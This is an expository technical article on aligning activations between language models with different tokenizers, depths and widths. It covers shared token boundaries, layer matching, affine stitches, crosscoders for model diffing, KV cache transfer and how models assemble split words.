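# Tokenizer, layer and architecture mismatches when aligning activations across language models

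## What must correspond before two models' activations can be compared

Activation alignment means deciding which internal vectors of one language model correspond to which internal vectors of another, and then translating between them. These vectors, called activations, are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes as it predicts what comes next in a text. Some research tools use activations directly. A probe is a small classifier that detects from the activations whether, for example, a model is about to answer wrongly. A steering vector is a direction added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Neither works unchanged on a different model, and *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) points out that rebuilding such tools takes more effort as releases speed up. Safety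 auditors also want to compare models' activations so that they can focus on what differs. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to using software that picks out the changed lines of a program so that a reviewer need not read the rest. Researchers call this kind of comparison model diffing.

Both uses first need a table of activations. Each row, called an aligned pair, holds two activations, one from each model, that the researcher treats as responses to the same stretch of text. When two models tokenize text differently or have different numbers of layers, there is no built-in pairing, so the researcher has to make a series of decisions about which activations to pair.

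### From a sentence to a grid of activations

A tokenizer cuts a sentence such as "Protests began in 1989." into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of whole words, pieces of words, numbers and punctuation marks. Each tokenizer has its own vocabulary and notation. *TokSuite* (2025) had to account for several differences in notation before matching vocabularies across tokenizers: one type of tokenizer puts "##" in front of some word pieces, another marks spaces with a special character, and the start of a text is marked in several different ways.

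The model then looks up a vector for each token. This vector begins the residual stream at that position, the running vector from which every later component takes its input and to which it adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed this way of looking at the transformer (the standard design of language models), and *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes it as the view on which the field has settled. A transformer layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position by itself. In the notation of *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), layer *l* changes the stream by plain addition:

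$$h_{l+1} = h_l + a_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the stream entering the layer, $a_l$ is the attention output and $m_l$ is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for each vocabulary entry, and these scores determine its prediction.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) explains that attention draws on the current position and those before it, while the MLP uses only the current position. In "Protests began in 1989", the vector at "in" can therefore carry information about "Protests began" but not about "1989".

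A model's depth is its number of layers, and its width is the number of entries in a residual-stream vector. Both can differ even between models in the same family. Three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, have 6, 12 and 24 layers and widths of 512, 768 and 1,024, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). Activations can also be read at different places within a layer, called sites. For example, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) has separate symbols for the residual stream before attention and the stream between attention and the MLP. Identifying an activation therefore requires the model, text position, layer and site.

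The residual stream is a safer place to compare models than activations outside it, since every ordinary transformer has one. Each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector for every token, and a model generating text stores them in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many parallel subnetworks, called experts, in place of one MLP, and a router sends each token through only a few of them. Keys and values have no obvious counterpart in a model with different attention, nor do expert outputs in a model without experts.

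### Four choices in a toy case

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) lists the differences that a common description of several models has to overcome: width, architecture, tokenization and the scale of the activations. In an imaginary example, Model A has 4 layers and a width of 3, and Model B has 6 layers and a width of 5. Model A splits the example sentence into six tokens (Prot, ests, began, in, 1989 and the full stop), and Model B splits it into seven (Pro, tests, began, in, 198, 9 and the full stop). With two sites in each layer, Model A yields 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 vectors and Model B yields 7 × 6 × 2 = 84. Pairing each vector from Model A with each from Model B gives 48 × 84 = 4,032 possible pairs for a four-word sentence.

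The first requirement is to match positions in the text. Pairing by token number fails by the end of the sentence, where the fifth token is "1989" in Model A and "198" in Model B, and Model B's seventh token has no partner. The usual remedy is to look for shared boundaries, points in the text where both tokenizers end a token. At each one, both models have processed exactly the same text. There are five here, which exclude the cuts after "Prot" and "Pro" and the cut inside "1989". Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) use this split number to explain their procedure in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They keep the activation at "1989" in one model and at "9" in the other, hoping that the last token of a split word captures the meaning of the whole word. A shared boundary does not guarantee that it does. Other researchers average over the tokens in the span instead.

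A control experiment in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives some idea of how much comparisons depend on matching token positions. The study counts pairs of neurons (single values inside the MLP) in different models that are each other's closest match, judged by how their responses correlate over aligned text. When the researchers shuffled one model's positions without changing its activation values, the count fell to roughly 20 to 100 matches and no longer grew regularly with model size. Occasional misalignments of one token would presumably do less damage than shuffling and be harder to notice, and even the shuffled data produced some matches.

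The layers must also correspond. The simplest rule matches them by relative depth, which is a layer's index divided by the number of layers. It pairs layer 2 of Model A with layer 3 of Model B because both are halfway through their models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) takes all its activations from this halfway point. Jiralerspong and Bricken also chose middle layers, and in one comparison paired layer 12 of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of a DeepSeek model. The rule is based on the assumption that two models do comparable work at the same relative depth.

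The site is easier to settle but also easier to get wrong, because researchers differ on whether they take the residual stream before or after the chosen layer. Kim and colleagues take it after, while Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, take it before. The stream after layer 2 is the same vector as the stream before layer 3, so two research groups can both write "layer 2" and mean vectors one layer apart, which is a quarter of the depth in Model A.

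With these choices made (shared boundaries, halfway, after the layer), the 4,032 candidates come down to five aligned pairs:

| Text ends at | Model A, after layer 2 | Model B, after layer 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | token 2 (ests) | token 2 (tests) |
| began | token 3 (began) | token 3 (began) |
| in | token 4 (in) | token 4 (in) |
| 1989 | token 5 (1989) | token 6 (9) |
| full stop | token 6 | token 7 |

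Scale affects what counts as a close match, though not which vectors share a row. Suppose Model A's vectors typically have length 2 and Model B's have length 20. A 10 per cent error then adds 0.04 to the squared error for Model A and 4 for Model B, a hundred times as much, so minimising the sum is almost entirely a matter of reducing Model B's error. To correct for this, Jiralerspong and Bricken rescale each model's activations to a median length of $\sqrt{(d_A+d_B)/2}$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the two widths. For the toy models this length is 2, so Model B's vectors shrink tenfold and the two errors become equal. For the GPT-OSS and DeepSeek pair, with widths of 2,880 and 4,096, it is about 59.

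### Pairing is one problem, mapping another

The table says which vectors go together. It does not say how to turn a list of three numbers into a list of five. That takes a map, and the simplest kind in use is the stitch, which Chen and colleagues define as an affine function, a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$h_B \approx h_A P + b$$

For the toy models, $P$ has 3 × 5 entries and $b$ has 5, so the stitch has 20 adjustable numbers. Chen and colleagues train one stitch in each direction, with a penalty that pushes each to undo the other. They choose the pair of layers before training, using a measure of correlation between the two models' activations, and keep that pair fixed.

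A stitch can fit well even when the rows are paired wrongly. In the toy case, each entry of Model B's vector depends on four adjustable numbers (three weights and a constant), so a stitch can reproduce any four rows of the table exactly, barring a coincidence in the numbers, even if someone has shuffled Model B's column. At a width of 4,096, the same holds for 4,097 rows. Training on far more rows than that and testing on text not used in training guards against this. Kim and colleagues, for instance, collected 1.42 million matched positions and set aside 2 per cent of the documents for testing.

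Testing on fresh text does not expose every bad pairing, though. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, the vectors after layers 3 and 4 of Model B are similar, and a stitch from Model A may predict both rather well. Sudakov and colleagues, whose method learns the layer pairing from data, found that each layer of one model typically draws on a range of layers in the other.

Work on image classifiers gives a stronger reason for caution. Researchers can use a stitch to connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another, then measure the hybrid's accuracy. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that such hybrids could be highly accurate even when the two layers were far apart, as long as the sending network's layer came later than the receiving network's. They suspect that the stitch finds vectors that differ from those the receiving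 layers normally get but happen to lead to similar answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends training the stitch to match the receiving network's activations directly, and *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) likewise attributes spurious similarity to judging by output alone. Chen and colleagues train directly on activations, which removes this loophole but does not solve the problem of neighbouring layers.

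The result also depends on the map's direction and flexibility. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports that one set of activations often predicts another while the reverse prediction fails, because information has been lost on one side. It also reports that affine maps give higher similarity scores than maps restricted to rotation and rescaling. A claim that two layers are similar is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of map and its direction.

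A linear map between two models' activations may fail because the models are organised differently or because the wrong layer was chosen. Before their main experiments, Kim and colleagues screened candidate models by fitting a linear map from each to a reference model and measuring how often a translated activation could be matched to its true partner among 4,096. Every candidate scored either at least 90 per cent or at most 5 per cent. The score alone is not enough to determine which explanation applies to a low-scoring model.

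### Dictionaries that two models share

A stitch translates whole vectors. Researchers often want to know what the vectors contain instead, and the main tool for this is the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and its decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the activation. Because only a few features are active at once, people can often tell what each one represents by reading the texts that activate it.

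A crosscoder extends this to two models or several layers at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it. For two models, the encoder takes both activations of an aligned pair, $x_A$ and $x_B$, and produces one list of feature strengths, $f$. Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activation from the common list. Training minimises

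$$\lVert x_A - \hat{x}_A(f)\rVert^2 + \lVert x_B - \hat{x}_B(f)\rVert^2$$

summed over all aligned pairs, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps $f$ sparse. The two terms are the reconstruction errors for Model A and Model B. Jiralerspong and Bricken used a dictionary of 131,072 features, of which about 200 were active for a given pair, and trained on 100 million pairs.

The two vectors in each row must be paired correctly because one list $f$ has to account for both. If $x_A$ responds to "1989" while $x_B$ responds to "198", the solution with the lowest training loss may use some features for Model A and others for Model B. A researcher would then find features that seem to belong to only one model. This error is especially serious for model diffing because the method is meant to find features that really are exclusive to one model.

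### Why a fine-tune is the easy case

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example to turn a predictor of raw text into an assistant. The fine-tuned model usually keeps the base model's tokenizer, depth and width, so each activation corresponds to one at the same token position, layer and dimension in the base model. Activation scales also tend to stay close. The exceptions are fine-tunes that add tokens to the vocabulary or remove layers.

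A base model and its fine-tune also share a coordinate system, because the fine-tune started from the base model's weights. Lindsey and colleagues relied on this when they trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They could compare a feature's directions in the two models without a stitch, and the directions were nearly the same for almost all the shared features. The directions differed for a few thousand features, which the researchers suspect represent concepts that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way. Even so, Jiralerspong and Bricken found in preliminary experiments that their method could struggle with a base model and its fine-tune.

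Separately trained models have no common coordinates, even when their widths match. In theory, the individual entries of a residual-stream vector have no special meaning, so entry 17 in one model has no reason to correspond to entry 17 in another. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* found that, contrary to this theory, some entries do stand out in real models, and provisionally traced this to Adam, a common training algorithm. But knowing which entries stand out in one model does not identify the corresponding entries in another.

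Between these extremes lie models of different sizes from one family. Chen and colleagues could compare such models at the same token, but still had to choose the layer and site and handle the difference in width. With unrelated models, one must also decide which tokens to compare. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that one may not know which layers are analogous in very different models, and suggested training a crosscoder on many layers at once. Jiralerspong and Bricken later used a single middle layer from each model in the first crosscoder comparisons across architectures.

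## Matching tokens through the text they cover

Both models receive the same string, so researchers can match tokens by where they end in the text, regardless of how many tokens came before. Matching becomes harder when a tokenizer alters the text, splits a character across tokens, or adds tokens that cover no text. Researchers must also choose which activation should represent a word that one model splits and the other keeps whole.

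### Shared boundaries as the overlap of two lists

Number the characters of a text and write down where each token ends. Tokenizer A turns the text into one increasing list of end positions, $E_A$, and tokenizer B into another, $E_B$. The shared boundaries are the positions that appear on both lists:

$$S = E_A \cap E_B$$

In *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs*, Yun, Lim and colleagues (2026) match tokens this way so that one model can take over another's KV cache. Their example shows how the open models Qwen3 and Ministral-3 split "The unbelievable result." into tokens. Each word after the first includes the space before it.

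| Character position | Qwen3 token ending there | Ministral-3 token ending there |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The | The |
| 9 | none | unbel |
| 12 | none | iev |
| 16 | unbelievable | able |
| 23 | result | result |
| 24 | full stop | full stop |

Both models have tokens ending at characters 3, 16, 23 and 24. All four Qwen3 tokens therefore get a partner, but only four of the six Ministral-3 tokens do (67 per cent). The pieces "unbel" and "iev" have no partner because no Qwen3 token ends at character 9 or 12.

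The share of tokens with a partner is $|S|/|E_A|$ for model A and $|S|/|E_B|$ for model B, and the two can differ a lot. $S$ cannot be longer than the shorter list, so if model A splits the text into $n_A$ tokens and model B splits it into a larger number $n_B$, at most $n_A/n_B$ of model B's tokens can have a partner. In the example, 4/6 of model B's tokens have one, which is the maximum.

Shared boundaries also divide the text into chunks that both models cover with whole tokens. Researchers need such chunks for distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's predictions, when the student and teacher have different tokenizers. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls a chunk a mismatch group if at least one model covers it with multiple tokens. Here the only mismatch group is "unbelievable".

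Character positions are sometimes too coarse to mark where a token ends. In the common UTF-8 encoding, an accented letter or an emoji takes several bytes, so "café" has four characters but five bytes. A tokenizer that works on bytes can end a token between the two bytes of "é", where there is a byte position but no character position. *TokEval* (2026), a suite of tests for tokenizers, counts tokens that result from merging across a character boundary. Listing end positions in bytes handles all these cases with the same formula.

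### Growing two windows until their text agrees

Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm uses no position numbers. It turns tokens back into text and compares the strings, moving through both token sequences together:

1. Place a pointer at the start of each sequence. Move each pointer past any tokens without content, such as whitespace and special tokens.
2. Decode the token at each pointer into text and normalise the two strings. If they are equal, store the two activations as an aligned pair, advance both pointers by one and go back to skipping.
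3. If they differ, open a window of one token at each pointer. Add tokens to whichever window holds the shorter text until the two windows hold the same text. If the lengths tie, Model B's window grows.
4. When the windows agree, store the activation at the last token of each, move both pointers past the windows and go back to skipping.
5. If the windows can grow no further without agreeing, stop and return the pairs collected so far.

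Only Model B splits the year, so the first comparison, "1989" with "198", fails. Because Model B's text is shorter, its window expands to include "9", and the strings match. For "unbelievable", the Ministral-3 window grows from "unbel" to "unbeliev" to the whole word, while the Qwen3 window does not change.

On well-behaved text, this should find the same boundaries as the overlap of the two lists, except those after skipped tokens. The procedure always extends the window that is behind, so neither window can run past a boundary that both lists share. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) uses a similar procedure for distillation and shows that its chunks are minimal, meaning that none can be divided into smaller matching chunks.

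The pseudocode does not define the normalising function, which presumably removes trivial differences such as a space attached to a word in one tokenizer and separate in the other. The procedure also skips whitespace, so line breaks and code indentation produce no pairs of their own. A comparison trained on these pairs is therefore unlikely to detect differences in what two models compute at the end of a paragraph.

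The early stop is more drastic. Suppose one decoded string has a curly quotation mark where the other has a straight one, and normalisation does not remove the difference. Every longer window contains the same discrepancy, so the windows grow to the end of the text without matching, and the algorithm discards everything after the last match. Comparing end positions in the original text would lose only the tokens around the quotation mark.

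### What a 99 per cent success rate measures

For each of their two model pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken audited the algorithm on 1,000 texts from their training mixture of web pages and chat logs.

| | Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Texts aligned | 992 (99.2%) | 991 (99.1%) |
| Texts that failed | 8 | 9 |
| Failures in chat | 7 | 7 |
| Failures in English-only text | 6 | 5 |
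| Failures with special characters | 6 | 8 |

The remaining failures involved Korean, Chinese or mixed-language text. For Llama and Qwen, the problem characters included curly quotation marks (three failures), box-drawing characters (two), specialised arrows (two) and an emoji sequence (one), and some texts contained more than one kind. For GPT-OSS and DeepSeek, they were quotation marks (six) and emoji made of several code points (three). The researchers attributed the emoji failures to how the two tokenizers handle multi-byte characters.

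Different splitting is probably not the whole explanation. If both tokenizers reproduce the text exactly, the end of the text is always a shared boundary, so growing windows should match there at the latest. Something in the decoding or comparison must prevent this. One candidate is the tie rule in the pseudocode. Suppose Model A splits an emoji into two tokens and Model B does not. Model A's first token decodes to a placeholder for a broken character, which is one character long, like the emoji. Because the lengths tie, Model B's window grows to include the next word, and Model A's window then has to grow until it covers the same text. The windows match one word late, and the pair at the emoji is lost. If the emoji is the last thing in the text, Model B has no tokens left to add and the algorithm reports a failure.

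That failure would lose one pair. A stray quotation mark in the first line of a long chat would lose nearly all of them, but the audit would count both failures the same. The audit's success rate also doesn't show how many tokens are paired. Two tokenizers that agreed only at the final full stop would produce one very large window on each side and a single aligned pair, and the audit would still count the text as a success. "The unbelievable result." also counts as a success, although a third of Ministral-3's tokens have no partner. It would be more useful to report the share of each model's tokens that ends up in a pair and the share lost to early stops. A researcher can compute both without running either model.

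Successfully matching the tokens in a text does not guarantee that the paired activations mean the same thing. The algorithm compares only strings, so its success rate would be the same for two models whose activations had nothing in common.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that the alignment failures do not matter for finding features, since similar content occurs in texts that did align and 100 million pairs leave plenty of examples. That seems right for most features, but the argument is weaker for a feature that responds to emoji or box-drawing characters, because the texts in which it is active are the most likely to fail to align.

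### Which activation stands for a split word

Qwen3 produces one vector for "unbelievable", and Ministral-3 produces three. Jiralerspong and Bricken keep only the last, at "able". Attention at that position can draw on the earlier pieces, whereas the vectors at "unbel" and "iev" are computed without access to the rest of the word. Experiments on how models assemble words from pieces can test whether the last vector represents the whole word.

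Averaging the three vectors would keep something from every piece, but it would mix the vector for the complete word with two that Ministral-3 computed before the word was complete. It would also change the scale. Three vectors of length 2 at right angles to each other have an average of length about 1.15, so split words would have systematically shorter vectors than whole ones. Yun and colleagues reject averaging because they want both vectors to come from the end of the same stretch of text. Their experiments don't test this objection, because they compare boundary matching with pairing by token number and not with averaging.

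This matching is easier in distillation because token probabilities can be combined. The log-probability of a chunk is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token can be used. *SimCT* (2026) divides this sum by the number of tokens to avoid penalising a chunk just because one tokenizer splits it into more pieces. Activations have no comparable rule for combining several vectors into one.

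**Falling back to an earlier boundary.** A system that transfers a KV cache can't skip unmatched tokens as a crosscoder can, because the receiving model needs an entry for every one of its own tokens. When Ministral-3 receives a cache from Qwen3, Yun and colleagues fill the entries for "unbel" and "iev" with the Qwen3 vector at "The", the last shared boundary before those tokens. The Qwen3 vector at "unbelievable" would be closer in content, but it would give the receiver information about text ahead of its position. For tokens before the first shared boundary, they use the sender's first vector.

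They measure the resulting mismatch as the average distance, in characters, between the end of each receiver token and the end of the sender token assigned to it:

$$m = \frac{1}{n_R}\sum_{j=1}^{n_R} \left| e^S_{a(j)} - e^R_j \right|$$

Here $n_R$ is the number of receiver tokens, $e^R_j$ is the end of receiver token $j$, and $e^S_{a(j)}$ is the end of the sender token assigned to it. For the example sentence the formula gives:

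| Direction | Shared boundaries with fallback | Pairing by token number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 to Ministral-3 | 2.5 characters | 4.5 characters |
| Ministral-3 to Qwen3 | 0 | 6.5 characters |

The entire 2.5 comes from the two fallback entries, which are off by 6 and 9 characters. On 48 documents of up to 32,000 characters, Yun and colleagues found that the mismatch from pairing tokens by number grew with document length, while the mismatch from boundary matching stayed small. Switching to pairing by number also hurt the receiver's answers more than replacing any other component they tested. Fallback is sensible for a cache, but its rows do not belong in a table of aligned pairs, because a map fitted to them would be trained to match "The" in one model with "unbel" in another.

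*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) matches tokens one at a time. It decodes each receiver token into text and re-encodes that text with the sender's tokenizer. If this produces one token, it pairs the two. If it produces several, it uses the longest, to lose as little of the string as possible. Using the first instead gave identical results for more than 80 per cent of sequences.

With "1989" in the receiver and "198" and "9" in the sender, choosing the first piece and choosing the longest piece both select "198", whereas the final-token rule would select "9". At "198", the sender has not yet processed the last digit. The first piece is often also the longest, so the high agreement between the two choices does not show that either is right. Re-encoding also treats each token alone, so a fragment such as "iev" may come back as tokens that the sender would never produce from the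 full sentence. Alabdulkareem, Tenison and colleagues (2026), in *Swarm Telepathy*, object that the method drops the extra tokens and possibly important information with them.

Their own system for cache transfer uses attention instead of fixed token pairs. It assigns each sender token a position in the receiver's sequence based on the midpoint of its characters, and a small trained network attends across the two sequences. When Ministral-3 sends to Qwen3, counting tokens from zero, "unbel", "iev" and "able" land at positions 0.73, 1.08 and 1.35, near Qwen3's "unbelievable" at position 1. To avoid drawing on later text, a receiver token may attend only to sender tokens that end no later than it does. All three pieces are available to "unbelievable", and training determines how much each contributes. The output is a translated cache rather than a list of pairs, so it cannot be used to train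 a stitch or an ordinary crosscoder.

**One vector per text.** Researchers can also avoid matching tokens by taking a single activation from each text, either at its end or averaged over all its tokens. Any two tokenizers that preserve the text share a boundary at its end. But each text then yields only one pair, so getting as many pairs as the 1.42 million matched positions that Kim and colleagues collected would require 1.42 million texts. The pairs would also provide no information about how the models handle particular words.

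The final-token rule is the best justified of these options for training a crosscoder or a stitch, because it keeps both vectors at the same point in the text. It also discards the most activations when words are split into several tokens.

### Tokens that cover no text

Many tokenizers add a special token at the start, which covers no characters and so is not on the list of end positions. Yun and colleagues match only tokens that contain text, and Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm skips special tokens. The difference in start tokens can still affect the first ordinary token, which is in first position in a model without a start token and second in a model with one.

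That difference could matter because activations at the first token can be unusually large. In the crosscoder training, some of the Qwen model's activations had norms up to ten times the median, especially at the first token. Such vectors would dominate the squared error, so at each training step Jiralerspong and Bricken excluded any activation whose norm was more than twice the median of its batch.

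Chat models add more of these tokens. Each model uses its own conversation template, with markers that show who is speaking and where a turn ends. These markers differ between models, so they have no common text to match. Fu and colleagues divide a conversation into template sections and message sections, and pad the shorter template section with filler tokens until both are the same length. Alabdulkareem and colleagues spread the positions of template tokens evenly. Yun and colleagues treat template tokens separately from the text.

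Padding keeps the sequences aligned, but it pairs tokens inside a template section by position alone. Pairs from the first word of the user's message onwards are still inexact, because each model has already processed its own template markers by then.

### Same text so far, different text next

Because attention reaches only backwards, two activations at a shared boundary are responses to the same text. They can still reflect slightly different information, because the place where a token ends can give away what comes next. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tokenizer that encodes "tokens" as one token but splits "tokenization" into "token" and "ization". With this tokenizer, a boundary after "token" means that the next letter is not "s". The researchers had to shift their boundaries by one byte to stop this from giving their model an unfair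 advantage. A second tokenizer might split "tokens" into "token" and "s". It would also put a boundary after "token", but that boundary would not rule out an "s".

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) defines this effect as tokenization bias. It occurs when the probability of the next byte, given the text so far, differs from its probability given the tokens so far:

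$$P(x_{n+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \neq P(x_{n+1} \mid t_1,\dots,t_k)$$

The $x$'s are bytes and the $t$'s are the tokens that encode them. The bias arises when a prompt ends in a token that is also part of a longer token. In the paper's simplest case, a model never predicts another "A" right after the token "A", even though the underlying text often repeats the letter.

The models also predict different units. After "The", the next token is "unbelievable" for Qwen3 and "unbel" for Ministral-3, so the final residual stream at "The" has to favour a different token in each model. A mismatch group therefore also affects the pair immediately before it, which every version of the boundary rule keeps. In the toy sentence "Protests began in 1989.", the pair at "in" matches, but the next token is "1989" for one model and "198" for the other. The conflict should be strongest in the last layers, which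 are closest to the prediction, and this is some reason to prefer the middle layers.

Distillation researchers cannot overlook the problem because they compare predictions. The strict objective in *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* compares the models' probabilities only at strictly aligned positions and only over shared vocabulary entries. *SimCT* extends the comparison to chunks that need several tokens in one of the models. Activation alignment could adapt the stricter approach by keeping a shared boundary only if the next token in each model covers the same text. In the example, this would remove the pair at "The" and keep those at "unbelievable" and "result". Training one stitch with this filter and one without it would show how much the next token matters.

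### Where the rule loses most

Every token without a partner lies in a mismatch group, so losses concentrate wherever tokenizers disagree. Published token counts set a floor under them. *TokAlign++* (2026) gives the average number of bytes per token for several tokenizers on different kinds of text. Because the finer tokenizer cannot have more partners than the coarser one has tokens, the ratio of two averages yields the smallest possible share of its tokens that must go unpaired:

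| Text | LLaMA3 and Qwen2 | LLaMA3 and Gemma | LLaMA3 and LLaMA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical web pages | 4.8% | 1.9% | 13.7% |
| ArXiv papers | 1.2% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Python code | 2.4% | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| VHDL (hardware design) code | 7.5% | 15.2% | 24.5% |

For LLaMA3 and Qwen2, the minimum share of tokens without a partner is low for every type of text. For LLaMA3 and Gemma, at least about a fifth of Gemma's Python tokens have no partner, while the minimum is 3 per cent or less for the two kinds of mathematical text. A comparison of two model families can therefore have plenty of matched token pairs in prose but far fewer in code.

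True losses can be far above the floor, because two tokenizers may split a text into the same number of tokens but cut it in different places. "Unbeliev / able" and "unbel / ievable" have two tokens each and share only the final boundary. This matters particularly for code. *Tokka-Bench* (2026) finds that the tokenizers of Llama 3.1, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS use almost the same number of bytes per token on programming languages, so the floor is near zero, but they may still cut the code in different places.

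*Are you going to finish that?* (2026) measured how often the end of a punctuation character in code falls inside a longer token. The rate was at least 50 per cent for every tokenizer tested except Gemma's, where it was 16.98 per cent. Gemma's tokenizer therefore ends a token after about 83 per cent of these characters, and each of the others does so after 50 per cent at most. If Gemma is paired with any of them, at least 33 per cent of the punctuation characters end a token in Gemma but not in the other model. Brackets and semicolons often mark the end of a statement or an argument, so the boundary rule drops many of these positions.

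Matching drops tokens from long numbers in a regular pattern. If one tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left and another takes them one at a time, "1234567" has three tokens in the first and seven in the second. The boundary rule pairs "123", "456" and "7" with the single digits "3", "6" and "7", and drops the other four digits.

The number of tokens per word also varies by language. *Tokka-Bench* reports that the GPT-OSS tokenizer averages 1.3 in English, 1.5 in French and 1.7 in German, and that the seven tokenizers it compares range from 2.2 to 3.7 in Czech and Polish. The average word therefore has 0.3 internal cuts in English and between 1.2 and 2.7 in Czech or Polish, and two tokenizers can disagree about each cut. If one tokenizer averaged 2.2 tokens per word and another averaged 3.7 on the same text, at least 40 per cent of the second one's tokens would have no partner. GPT-2's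 tokenizer, which is older, uses 7.5 tokens per word in Hindi, so a model that kept Hindi words whole could supply partners for only about 13 per cent of those tokens.

In Chinese, which is written without spaces between words, even word endings are not reliable places to match tokens. *Are you going to finish that?* found that between 14 and 25 per cent of Chinese word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. Any pair that includes the tokenizer with the highest rate can therefore share at most 75 per cent of word endings. Tokens can be longer still relative to the script in Thai, where Gemma 3's tokenizer uses 0.37 tokens per character, or one token for nearly three characters. If another model read Thai one character at a time, at most 37 per cent of its tokens would have a match in Gemma 3.

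## Experiments that change the tokenizer

At a shared token boundary, two models have processed the same text, but their activations may not have comparable content. Comparability is most doubtful when one model splits a word that the other keeps whole. Researchers have studied this by splitting words differently within one model and by training models that differ only in their tokenizers.

### How a split word comes together

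In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the activation at a word's last token represents the whole word. They took words that Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model, normally encodes as one token, and randomly split each into two to five tokens. After each layer, they searched the vocabulary for the entry whose input vector best matched the activation at the last token. Around layer 15, the best match was the original word for more than 80 per cent of words, and the rate fell in later layers. The search found the original word in at least one layer for 93.2 per cent of words. When typos caused the split, the rate peaked at about 40 per cent.

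Words that the tokenizer always splits have no vocabulary entry, so the researchers tested them by inserting the last token's activation into a prompt designed to make the model repeat a word. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the full word in 64 per cent of cases. For 22.6 per cent of words, it failed with activations from every layer. This doesn't prove that the activations lacked the word, since they may contain it in a form that the model cannot use as input.

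The last token does seem to be the right one to take activations from. A simple classifier distinguished real words from shuffled word pieces with 89 per cent accuracy using last-token activations, and 61 per cent using activations from one token earlier. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

Kaplan and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the model uses the assembled word. They asked it for the capitals of countries whose names they had split in two. Accuracy was 95 per cent with whole names and 88 per cent with split ones. Removing the MLP outputs that matched the full name, in about 5 per cent of layers, cut accuracy to 41 per cent, compared with 74 per cent when they removed as many random MLP outputs.

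These experiments compare a split word with its input vector, but activation alignment needs a comparison between a split word and a whole word at the same layer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) made this comparison by running each word through Llama2-7B in both forms and measuring the cosine similarity between the two activations near the end of the network. The model's top prediction for the next token was the same for both forms 78 per cent of the time in the most similar fifth of split words, and 24 per cent of the time in the least similar fifth.

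One of the study's examples shows how the final-token rule can fail. The word "advanced" leads to sensible continuations such as "technology" when it is split as "ad" and "vanced", but to "raft" and "iet" when it is split as "advance" and "d", as if the "d" had started "draft" or "diet". A string-matching algorithm would accept both splits. Such failures may be rarer in ordinary text, because these splits are artificial. But the study leaves out words that the tokenizer always splits, and those words matter most for pairing.

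Busigin and Pinter also found where the model starts to assemble a word from its pieces. They copied activations from a word that the model had assembled well into one that it had not, and measured how far the second word's final activation moved towards the first word's. For pairs with the same last piece, such as "poor" and "error" when both are split before "or", copying one attention output in the model's second layer closed 53 per cent of the gap. For pairs with the same first piece, such as "folder" and "food", copying that attention output closed 1 per cent, while copying the MLP output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings in the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) supports the claim about attention by showing that some heads in GPT-2 have weights that favour earlier tokens likely to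 form a word with the current one, as "sap" does with "iens".

Words with more pieces take more layers to assemble. Going from two pieces to three added about three layers, and each further piece added less than one. Across twelve models, assembly was concentrated in the first 6 to 30 per cent of the layers. It took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside attention to represent token order, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position. Two models may therefore be at different stages of assembling the same word at an early layer, but assembly should usually be complete in both by halfway, which supports the common choice of a middle layer.

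Researchers may also be able to remove bad pairs by using a linear probe to drop split words whose last activation probably does not represent the whole word. One such probe used only early-layer activations to predict whether the model would combine a word's tokens into a representation of the word. On natural text, it ranked a word that the model combined above one that it did not 97 per cent of the time.

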